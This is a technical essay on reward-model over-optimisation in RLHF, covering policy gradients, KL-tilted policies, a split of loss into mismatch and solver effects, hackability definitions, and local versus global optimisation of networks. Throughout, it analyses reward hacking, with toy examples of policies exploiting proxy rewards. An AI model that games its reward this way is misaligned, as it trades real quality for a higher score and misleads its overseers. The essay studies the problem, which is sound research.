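# Do Local Optima in Learned Reward Models Make Over-Optimisation Worse?

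## Reward models, over-optimisation, and the three surfaces that are called nonconvex

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People cannot judge every answer produced during training, so developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people want, and with enough training it keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

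The usual explanation for over-optimisation is that the proxy is imperfect, and that is certainly part of it. But the training process matters too. It improves the language model in small steps, with no guarantee of reaching the best possible score, so the model might settle on the first trick that raises its score even though the reward model would score a quite different trick higher. It is much less clear whether this happens in practice, and whether it makes over-optimisation worse or milder.

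### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that it is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that political positions change and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer. A preference dataset contains many such records, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

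The reward model assigns a single number r(x, y) to a prompt and a response. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to choices:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to all of them would not change the fit.

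The South African example also shows how a reward model goes wrong. GPT-4's answer is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these the user liked. More comparisons will separate some of these features but not others. If longer answers are usually better in the data, the reward model can learn to reward length. The labels are also noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites annotator agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two well-known RLHF projects.

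### Training a policy on the scores

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is a policy, a probability distribution π_θ(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x, where θ is the network's weights. The model it started from is the reference policy, π_ref. The simplest form of training adjusts θ to maximise the expected proxy reward, J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], averaged over prompts and the policy's own responses.

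Policy gradient methods climb this average by following its slope. For one prompt the average is the sum of π_θ(y | x) r(x, y) over all possible responses. Differentiating it, and using the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, gives

∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)].

This is an average over the policy's own responses, so one can estimate it by sampling. Each training step draws responses, scores them, and shifts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the survey of the same title) shows that subtracting a baseline from the score leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. The score minus the baseline is the response's advantage.

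The reward model enters this formula only through the scores it assigns to sampled responses, so the method never computes how editing a response would change its score. A response that the policy never samples also has no effect on the estimated gradient, however high its score would be.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. For every token (a word or piece of a word), it computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the batch was drawn, and clips this ratio to the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Once a token with a positive advantage passes the upper limit, its term in the objective becomes flat and it contributes no more gradient until the next batch. PPO also trains another network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come at each token, and uses this prediction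 as a baseline.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, does not use a value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that step.

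### The KL penalty, the tilted policy and best-of-n

Maximising expected reward alone has a degenerate solution. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring text, and this would be so even if the reward were a perfect record of what people want. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

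KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))], with y drawn from π.

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. People in the field speak of "KL distance", though Lambert notes that it is not a true distance; KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π), for instance, generally differ. The penalised objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets how much reward must be gained to justify each extra nat. The best policy for this objective has a closed form:

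π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets it out in full. For a given prompt, one can rewrite the penalised objective as β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality the divergence in the other term is never negative, and it vanishes only when π equals π*. So there is exactly one optimum. It is the tilted policy: the reference policy with its probabilities tilted towards high scores. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also uses the word "tilted", but it writes exp(βr), so its β is the inverse of the one here.

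Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless response a probability of one in a thousand, and the reward model scores it 5 points above every other response, all of which score the same. With β = 1, the tilted policy produces the worthless response 13% of the time, at a KL of about 0.5 nats. With β = 0.5, it does so 96% of the time, at about 6.4 nats. The reward model is the same in both cases, and both policies are exact optima.

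The tilted policy has a known formula, but a network still has to be trained to sample from it, and Korbak and colleagues observe that the policy may lie outside the set of distributions the network can represent. They distinguish between specifying the wrong target and approximating the target badly. In the textbook, Lambert describes the KL penalty to a reference policy as the most popular form of control in RLHF as of 2026, but adds that many developers turn it off when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

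There is a way of optimising against a reward model that changes no weights. Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. To compare it with trained policies, researchers need to know how far it moves from the reference policy, and the formula they commonly use is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound on the true KL, not an equality as earlier work had claimed. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better output almost every time, and its true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true KL when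 every response is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice. That is often a fair assumption for long texts but a poor one for short answers.

Best-of-n doesn't follow a gradient, so it can't get stuck in a local optimum, but it can miss responses that are rarely sampled. The worthless response from the made-up case has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws and a 63% chance in 1,000.

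### Over-optimisation

As the number of training steps or the KL increases, the proxy reward and the gold reward, meaning the true quality that the proxy should track, both rise at first. Then the gold reward flattens, peaks and starts to fall, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Over-optimisation is the stretch after the peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published systematic measurements of this pattern in 2023.

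Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published an earlier and simpler demonstration in 2022, which Lambert reproduces. They split a preference dataset in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy on one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score stopped carrying over to the other model's score. The second model is also a proxy fitted to the same kind of data, so this kind of experiment cannot reveal faults that both models share.

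Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may earn high proxy reward even on prompts that were not in its training data. Lambert attributes over-optimisation to the metric, which was slightly wrong from the start.

The location of the peak is related to the reward model's training data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, report that high scores go along with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends on superficial features. Liu and colleagues make a corresponding statistical argument that the error that matters is the error on the responses the optimiser chooses, not the average error on held-out comparisons,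 because optimisation selects responses that the reward model overrates.

Given that last phrase, the optimiser could matter. Lambert's possible sources of failure include optimisation error in training the policy, as well as a reward model that can't fit the preferences or overfits to them. Lambert calls it an open question which kinds of error produce which failures.

### Stationary points, optima and plateaus

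The gradient of a function gives its slope in every direction. A stationary point is where the gradient is zero. It may be a local optimum, which no small change improves, though a distant point may be better. It may also be the global optimum, which is the best point anywhere, or a saddle, where the function rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass. A plateau is a region where the gradient is almost zero although improvement is still possible.

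If a loss is convex (shaped like a bowl), every local minimum is a global minimum. Likewise, if a reward is concave (shaped like a dome), every local maximum is a global maximum. "Nonconvex" is used loosely for surfaces without this guarantee. A nonconvex surface may still have no bad local optima, and if it does have them, a training run may not stop at one.

In practice, people mostly see a training curve that has gone flat. A local optimum, a saddle and a plateau can all look like this for a long time.

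### Three surfaces

Discussions of "nonconvexity in reward models" often slide between three different functions.

| Surface | What varies | Height | What "stuck" would mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting surface | The reward model's weights | Loss on the human comparisons | Other weights would fit the comparisons better, but no small change of weights does |
| Score surface | The response | The reward model's score | A distant response scores higher, but no neighbouring one does |
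| Policy surface | The policy's weights | Expected proxy reward, usually minus the KL penalty | A distant setting of the weights does better, but no small change does |

The shape of the fitting surface depends on how much of the network developers train. They could freeze a pretrained language model, use its internal representation of a response as features (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 12,288 in GPT-3), and fit only a linear score on top. As Liu and colleagues note, this is logistic regression on feature differences, so the loss is convex. Developers now usually train the whole network end to end, which removes the guarantee of convexity.

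Getting stuck in a local optimum on the fitting surface would produce a different reward model, possibly a worse one. But the standard pipeline fixes the reward model before policy training begins, so its errors affect training in the same way whatever caused them. A perfect fit would not remove these errors either, because a low loss on the comparisons is little evidence that the model accurately scores responses unlike any in the dataset. The dispute about local optima and over-optimisation therefore concerns the score surface and the policy surface.

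Text is discrete, so whether a response is a local optimum on the score surface depends on which responses count as its neighbours. The neighbours could be all responses that differ from it in a single token, in which case a 200-token response over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about ten million. They could also be responses that differ in one sentence, or paraphrases.

The choice of neighbourhood determines what counts as a local optimum. Take the South African question again, and suppose the reward model gives "Jacob Zuma" a score of 1, "Cyril Ramaphosa" a score of 3, and the hybrids "Cyril Zuma" and "Jacob Ramaphosa" a score of −2. If neighbours differ in one word and these are the only words available, "Jacob Zuma" is a local optimum, since changing either word lowers the score. If neighbours can differ in the whole name, it is not a local optimum, since switching to "Cyril Ramaphosa"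 raises the score. A claim that a reward model has many local optima therefore needs to specify a neighbourhood, and the relevant one matches the moves the training process can make.

Policy gradient methods do not edit responses. They move probability between them, and that can carry a policy straight across a dip in the score surface. Suppose the policy writes its answer word by word. It starts with "Cyril" with probability p, and it continues "Cyril" with "Ramaphosa" with probability q and with "Zuma" otherwise. After "Jacob" it always writes "Zuma". The expected score is then

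(1 − p) × 1 + p × (3q − 2(1 − q)) = 1 + p(5q − 3).

When q is above 0.6, increasing p always raises the average, and the one-word local optimum on the score surface is no obstacle. When q is below 0.6, starting with "Cyril" lowers the average, so a policy that always answers "Jacob Zuma" is at a local optimum of the policy surface too. This shows that the policy surface need not be concave.

So the same reward model can trap one policy and not another, depending on where training starts. A pretrained language model asked about South Africa's president starts on the easy side, because it nearly always follows "Cyril" with "Ramaphosa". For an exploit built from text that the reference policy hardly ever writes, training could start on the other side. If p is also so small that the first token ("Cyril" in the example) never appears in a batch, the sampled gradient carries no information about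 that branch, whatever the value of q.

A policy can stop below the reward model's highest score without being stuck in a local optimum. In the made-up case with β = 1, the exact optimum of the penalised objective still gives 87% of its probability to responses that score 5 points below the top. A run that ends there has found the global optimum of its objective, so a more aggressive optimiser would not help unless someone also lowered β.

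## Separating the harm done by the proxy from the harm done by the optimiser

When a policy trained on a reward model turns out badly, we can compare it with the best policy the developer could have had and with the policy a perfect optimiser would have found using the same reward model. The gap between the best policy and the perfect optimiser's policy is due to the reward model. Any remaining harm comes from where training stopped.

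### The decomposition

Write J(π) for a policy's expected gold reward and Ĵ(π) for its expected proxy reward. (The policy gradient formula above used J for the proxy average.) Fix a set of allowed policies, such as all policies within a given KL budget. Three members of this set matter:

- π* has the highest gold reward.
- π̂ has the highest proxy reward. Under a KL budget it is the tilted policy for some value of β.
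- π_s is the policy at which training stops.

Adding and subtracting J(π̂) splits the total loss in two:

J(π*) − J(π_s) = [J(π*) − J(π̂)] + [J(π̂) − J(π_s)].

The left bracket is the mismatch loss, the gold reward lost by maximising the proxy perfectly. It can't be negative, because π̂ belongs to the set and π* has the highest gold reward in it. The right bracket is the solver effect. It can have either sign, because it compares the gold rewards of π̂ and π_s, and π̂ is only guaranteed to have at least as much proxy reward. The solver effect is positive when stopping short of the proxy's maximum lowered the gold reward, and negative when it raised it.

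The total can't be negative either, so protection can at most cancel the mismatch loss. A perfect reward model has no mismatch loss, so stopping short can never help.

The solver effect covers every reason a run might end somewhere other than π̂. The run may have reached a local optimum, but it may also be on a plateau, or the developer may have ended it early. So a large solver effect doesn't by itself show that local optima were responsible.

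The usual terms obscure whether the solver makes the outcome better or worse. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, treats RLHF as a series of approximations, any of which can take the outcome further from what was wanted. The solver effect is negative when the solver's approximation brings the outcome closer instead. In lecture slides, Lambert uses "optimisation error" to mean the policy training too hard against the reward model, which is the opposite of stopping short. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) uses the same phrase for the distance to a stationary point of the training objective, so a run stuck at a poor local optimum has no optimisation error under that definition.

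Some analyses assume that the solver effect is zero. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) assumes that policy gradient reaches the tilted policy, and studies the errors that remain. Its simplest case has three responses with gold rewards 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, the best fit scores the third response infinitely higher than the first, so a policy that maximises the fitted score always gives the third response and gets a gold reward of 0 instead of 1. All of this loss is mismatch loss.

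The two terms are not independent, though, because a change to the reward model moves π̂ and can also move the point where training stops. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that policy gradient on the exact gold reward can stall near a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time, and that scoring that response too low can make gold reward rise faster. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, but it shows that a more accurate reward model need not give a better policy after a fixed amount of training.

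### Nine responses in a row

In a simple example, a prompt has nine possible responses, at positions 0 to 8, with proxy scores 2, 3, 5, 4, 3, 6, 9, 5, 1. Only adjacent responses are neighbours, and each policy always gives one fixed response. A hill-climber moves to its better-scoring neighbour and stops when neither neighbour is an improvement. If it starts at position 0, its score rises from 2 to 3 to 5, and it stops at position 2. The highest proxy score is 9, at position 6.

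Now suppose the best gold score is 8, at position 5, and consider two possibilities for the gold scores at the positions that matter.

| | Gold where training stops (position 2) | Gold at the proxy's maximum (position 6) | Mismatch loss | Solver effect | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case one | 1 | 7 | 8 − 7 = 1 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 |
| Case two | 6 | −4 | 8 − (−4) = 12 | −4 − 6 = −10 | 2 |

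A better optimiser would have recovered 6 of the 7 points in case one but lost 10 points in case two, because there the proxy's maximum is a terrible exploit and the hill-climber stopped before reaching it. The reward model and the solver are the same in both cases, and during training the developer sees only a proxy score that rises to 5 and goes flat. The developer could not tell which case it was by studying the proxy's shape.

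The result also depends on where the climber starts. A climber that starts at positions 0 to 3 ends at position 2, but one that starts at positions 4 to 8 reaches position 6 and has no solver effect. A run that starts at position 4 and stops after one step ends at position 5, the best response. Its solver effect is −1 in case one and −12 in case two, although it did not stop at a local optimum.

### What the worst-case bound leaves open

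There is a standard way to limit the total loss. Suppose the proxy and gold rewards differ by at most ε on every response, so that their averages under any policy also differ by at most ε. Suppose π_s falls δ short of the proxy's maximum, so that Ĵ(π_s) = Ĵ(π̂) − δ. Then

J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε = Ĵ(π_s) + δ + ε ≤ J(π_s) + δ + 2ε.

The outer inequalities use the bound on the error, and the middle one holds because π̂ maximises the proxy. The total loss is therefore at most 2ε + δ. *Simulation-Optimization of Systems of Optimizers* (2026) states the case δ = 0 for surrogates in general, and adds that the bound on the loss falls from 2ε to ε if the surrogate errs only optimistically. Likewise, if a reward model never underrates responses, the first step above needs no ε, and the loss is at most ε + δ.

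It is tempting to read 2ε + δ as a bill, with one item for the reward model's errors and another for stopping short. But it is only a ceiling, and raising a ceiling doesn't move what is underneath it. The same assumptions bound the solver effect from both sides:

δ − 2ε ≤ J(π̂) − J(π_s) ≤ δ + 2ε.

So stopping short is certain to hurt only when δ is larger than 2ε. With ε = 3 and δ = 1, the solver effect is −5 if the proxy overrates π̂ by 3 and underrates π_s by 3, and +7 if the errors are reversed. The upper bound on the total loss is 7 in both cases.

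An exploit is by definition a response that the reward model scores far above its gold reward, so where over-optimisation is severe, ε is large and the sign is undetermined. In the nine-response example, δ is 4. In case one, ε must be at least 4, so the ceiling is at least 12, while the actual loss is 7. In case two, ε must be at least 13, so the ceiling is at least 30, while the actual loss is 2.

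The ceiling is so loose in case two because ε has to cover the error at position 6, which training never reaches. The chain of inequalities uses the error only at π* and π_s. *One-sided certification of surrogate near-minimizers* (2026) similarly objects to uniform error bounds because they constrain regions the surrogate cannot select, and replaces them with a comparison restricted to the surrogate's near-optimal points. That comparison is not enough by itself, and the paper gives examples in which the surrogate isn't too optimistic at the point it selects but the loss is still arbitrarily large because the true optimum is elsewhere.

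For reward models, ε can also mislead because adding 10 to every score raises it without changing which policy is best. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) avoids this by bounding the loss of an exact optimiser by the largest error in the *difference* between two responses' rewards, provided the policy class is rich enough to contain that optimum. This error is still a maximum over all pairs of responses, including pairs no training run would produce. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject uniform bounds as a basis for defining reward hacking because many realistic proxies are wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

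### Defining reward hacking without an optimum

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, avoid the question of where training stops. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

With J₁ as the proxy, this means that some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. "Optimising" here means only running a search that tends towards policies with higher proxy reward. The search need not reach a global optimum, or even a local one. The paper avoids that assumption because deep reinforcement learning often converges to suboptimal policies, and a better optimiser can suddenly change behaviour. Its example is the simulated running robot Half-Cheetah, where improved optimisation produced a cartwheel that scored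 so far above earlier gaits that it broke the simulator.

Their introductory example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner if cleaned. If the robot can choose which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. Under the second proxy, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner's reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two rooms.

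When policies can randomise, almost every proxy is hackable. Suppose three responses have proxy scores of 2, 1 and 0 and gold scores of 2, 0.5 and 0, so their ranking is the same under both. A policy that gives the top response 45% of the time and the bottom one otherwise earns an average of 0.9 on both rewards. Switching to a policy that always gives the middle response raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the gold reward to 0.5.

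Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a set of policies includes one from which it is possible to move a little in every direction without leaving the set. Two rewards can then be unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies the same way or one of them is constant there. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so unless one reward is constant or both increase in exactly the same direction, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if the set contains only policies within some small margin of the proxy's maximum, so getting close to the maximum doesn't make further improvement on the proxy safe.

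Both cases of the nine-response example are hackable, because moving from position 5 to position 6 raises the proxy from 6 to 9 and lowers the gold reward. The definition therefore can't be used to distinguish the harmful solver effect from the protective one. Skalse and colleagues didn't intend it to be, and they note that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking in practice. They suggest that future work weight hackability by the probability of encountering a given sequence of policies during optimisation, which would make the measure depend on the solver.

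Laidlaw and colleagues do refer to an optimum when they define a hackable proxy. They start with a base policy, such as the reference policy in RLHF, and require the proxy to be positively correlated with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it gets less true reward than the base policy.

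Suppose that in the nine-response example the base policy meets the correlation condition and has a gold value of 3. In case one, the trained policy's gold value falls to 1, so hacking has occurred, but the proxy isn't hackable because its optimum has a gold value of 7. In case two, the proxy is hackable, but the trained policy has a gold value of 6 and so hasn't hacked it. The two halves of the definition can give different results when training doesn't reach the optimum.

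### Measuring both terms

Measuring either term requires J, which is expensive to estimate by having people judge every response. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a synthetic setup in which a fixed gold reward model replaces the human judges and labels the data for training the proxy. J(π) is then the average gold score of the policy's responses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the same setup. Zhu and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 125 million and 3 billion.

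A gold model is still a network that a policy can exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a large reward model as the true reward, but chose not to train a policy directly on it because they found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation.

With a gold model, one can estimate J(π_s) using only samples from the trained policy. J(π̂) is harder to estimate because no training run is guaranteed to reach π̂. But the tilted policy has a formula, so one can estimate averages under it by reweighting responses from the reference policy (importance sampling). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) derives the reweighting identity for RLHF, including the case where the reward model is wrong.

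1. Estimate the trained policy's KL from the reference policy, by averaging log(π_s/π_ref) over its own responses. Call this K.
2. Draw a large pool of N responses to each prompt from the reference policy, and give each one a proxy score rᵢ and a gold score gᵢ.
3. Choose a β and weight each response by wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β). The estimate of J(π̂) is Σwᵢgᵢ / Σwᵢ, and the estimated KL is Σwᵢrᵢ / (βΣwᵢ) − log(Σwᵢ/N).
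4. Adjust β until this KL, averaged over prompts, equals K.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with gold scores in place of proxy scores in the weights. The resulting average gold score estimates J(π*).

Subtraction then gives the mismatch loss and the solver effect. Without matched KL, the comparison would mix the effect of a poor search with the effect of a larger KL budget. At matched KL, the tilted policy is the proxy's global optimum, because a policy with higher proxy reward and no more KL would also score higher on the penalised objective, which the tilted policy maximises. If the network can't represent the tilted policy, the resulting shortfall also counts towards the solver effect.

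The pool also shows whether training stopped short at all. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates the best achievable value of the penalised objective, β log Z(x), by averaging exp(r/β) over reference samples. At matched KL, the proxy shortfall satisfies

Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π_s) = β KL(π_s‖π̂).

A small shortfall relative to β therefore means that the two policies are nearly the same, so their gold rewards must also be close. For example, a shortfall of 0.02 with β = 1 corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of responses then differ by at most 0.1. If gold scores run from 0 to 10, the solver effect is at most 1 point in either direction. Unlike 2ε + δ, this limit requires no assumption about the reward model's errors.

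The main obstacle is how large the pool of responses must be. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that roughly exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for reweighting when the logarithm of the weights doesn't vary much around its mean under the target distribution. That is about 150 responses per prompt at 5 nats, 22,000 at 10 nats and 485 million at 20 nats. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates exp(KL) as the critical threshold and uses the theorem to derive an error term that shrinks only as the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. Lambert notes that PPO typically uses much more KL than best-of-n. The method therefore suits lightly trained policies much better than heavily trained ones, which are the most likely to be over-optimised.

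It is also hard to tell when a pool is too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the usual check, the estimated variance, can look acceptable long before the estimate is accurate. They propose dividing the largest weight by the sum of the weights, averaging this ratio over repeated pools, and accepting a pool size when the average is below a threshold such as 0.01.

They give a counterexample to their own check, and it closely resembles a rare exploit. Suppose the reference policy writes some worthless response once in a million draws, and the reward model scores it 20β above all the others, which score the same. The tilted policy gives this response 99.8% of the time. A pool of 1,000 will almost certainly not contain it, yet the check gives about 0.002, which passes easily. A policy trained on sampled responses would probably miss the exploit too, so the measurement would show almost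 no solver effect when the true effect was large and protective. Experiments that run optimisers of different strength against one reward model approximate this measurement, but a stronger optimiser can also miss an exploit this rare.

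## The view that local optima add to the harm

Engineers often train a neural network to stand in for an expensive simulation, then search for the input that maximises the network's output. Such a network is called a surrogate, and a reward model is another example. These searches often end at a local optimum even though much better inputs exist. If policy training does the same, weak search causes part of the harm that people blame on reward models. The policy would be stuck on a simple exploit, and a better optimiser would have moved it to responses that score higher and are also better. The solver effect would then be positive.

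Local optima add to the harm only if local search misses responses with higher proxy reward and those responses are also better than the ones it finds. Research on numerical optimisation can provide evidence only about the first condition. Evidence about the second has to come from reinforcement learning, where an experimenter can score the same behaviour on both proxy reward and actual quality.

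### What local and global solvers guarantee

A local solver improves its current point by small steps and stops when no small step helps. *Escaping local minima with derivative-free methods* (Cartis, Roberts and Sheridan-Methven, 2019) describes local solvers that use derivatives as successful and scalable but, by construction, easily trapped in or near local optima. Under the usual theorem, such a solver approaches a stationary point wherever it starts. Optimisation researchers confusingly call this "global convergence", although the stationary point need not be the global optimum. The starting point determines which stationary point the solver reaches, and the solver gives no estimate of how much better the global optimum is.

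Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 3 and the output

f(x) = x − 3 ReLU(x − 1) + 5 ReLU(x − 2).

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, v), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls to −1 at x = 2, and rises again to 2 at x = 3. Gradient ascent from x = 0.5 climbs to x = 1 and stops there, where the output is half its maximum.

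A common remedy is to restart the search. Cartis and colleagues modified a local solver to search a wider region whenever progress stalls, and found the modified solver competitive with global solvers on 50 standard test problems with up to 50 variables. They call the method a heuristic and claim no guarantee. In the tiny network, a restart helps only if it lands beyond x = 2.

A global solver does come with a guarantee. The standard method, branch and bound, tracks the best output found so far and an upper limit on the output for any input. It gets the upper limit by solving a relaxed version of the problem, which is easier because it drops some of the constraints. While the gap between the two numbers exceeds a chosen tolerance, it splits the problem into cases, computes a limit for each, and discards any case whose limit is no higher than the best output found. The remaining gap certifies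 that no other input can beat the best one found by more than that amount.

### Turning a network into a mixed-integer program

To use branch and bound on a ReLU network, one has to write the network as a list of constraints. A ReLU neuron has only two modes: it is off and outputs 0, or it is on and outputs its input. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give the standard translation. Suppose a neuron's input v always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. Give the neuron a switch z, which must be 0 or 1, and require its output y to satisfy

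y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ v − L(1 − z), y ≤ Uz.

These constraints force y to be 0 when z = 0 and to equal v when z = 1. Every constraint is linear, and some variables must be whole numbers, so the result is a mixed-integer linear program. A neuron that stays on or off for every allowed input needs no switch. The program needs one switch for each of the other neurons, which Tsay (2026) calls unstable in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*.

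The relaxed problem lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which makes it an ordinary linear program that computers can solve quickly. In the tiny network, the relaxed maximum is 2.67, at x = 1. Setting the second neuron's switch to 1/3 allows that neuron to output 1/3 there, although its real output is 0, and the weight of 5 turns this into an extra 1.67. So if gradient ascent has already found the output of 1, the maximum must be between 1 and 2.67. The solver then considers the second neuron's off and on cases separately. With the neuron off, x is at most 2 and no output exceeds 1. With the neuron on, the upper bound is 2, and the network reaches it at x = 3, which proves that 2 is the maximum.

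This took one split because the network has only two unstable neurons. Each further unstable neuron can double the number of on-off patterns. Tsay explains that the limits also loosen with depth, because the solver computes each layer's input ranges from those of the layer before, and the overestimates accumulate. Even a single neuron can have a very loose relaxation. If a neuron sums 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, the relaxed problem can give it an output of 50 at a point where its real output is 0, according to a formula from Anderson and colleagues.

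Exact solving therefore becomes too slow even for small networks. Anderson and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits, with under 800 ReLU neurons, and used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to find the small change to an image that would most favour a wrong label. With the standard translation, Gurobi failed to prove optimality within 30 minutes on 79 of 100 images. A tighter translation was about seven times faster on average. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, gave Gurobi an hour on networks with random weights. They report that it was very unlikely to finish except on the smallest networks, which had ten inputs and one layer of 100 neurons. Tsay cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude by training surrogates to have fewer unstable neurons and tighter relaxations, but this requires planning for the solver before training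 the network.

Reward models built from language models are far larger. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 feed-forward neurons per token, so a 200-token response involves more than seven million. The exact translation above also doesn't apply, because these neurons aren't ReLUs and the attention layers multiply activations together. In practice, developers can optimise against such a model only with local methods, which don't prove that the solution they find is the global optimum.

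### How much gradient search leaves behind

Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested local search on large networks in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*. They used 36 network shapes, with 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs, two to eight hidden layers, and 100, 1,000 or 10,000 neurons per layer. For each shape they generated 20 random networks, and gave each method two hours per network to find the input with the highest output.

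The baseline was projected gradient ascent, which steps along the gradient and moves back inside the allowed range if the step leaves it. The second method adds perturbation: after a run of very small improvements, it restarts from a random displacement of the best point so far. It doesn't use a small gradient as the trigger because a ReLU network's gradient need not shrink near a local maximum. The network is made of flat pieces, each with a constant gradient, and a local maximum usually sits at an edge between pieces, where the slope changes abruptly. The third method also lengthens its steps when they are too short to cross several pieces. The fourth, which Tong, Cai and Serra had introduced, uses linear programming to find the best point on the current piece, moves slightly past it onto the next piece, and repeats until nothing improves.

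Both perturbed versions outperformed plain gradient ascent overall after 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The linear-programming walk was best only on the smallest combinations of depth and width. The perturbed method's advantage over plain ascent shrank at a width of 10,000, where each step takes longest. Tong and colleagues infer that perturbation probably helps late in a run, after plain ascent has become stuck in a local optimum.

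That is a reasonable inference, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Restarts also help searches that are moving slowly across a plateau, as some of these probably were. In a case study on a network with six layers of 1,000 neurons, the same authors found that the perturbed method converged poorly at learning rates of 5 and 50, because the gradients of deep networks with such weights are tiny. When tuning for the main experiment, they had tried learning rates no higher than 5, so plain ascent may have been taking steps that were too short in the deeper networks. The experiment also compared the four methods only with each other. No exact solver was used to find the true maximum, so nobody knows how far the best method fell short of it.

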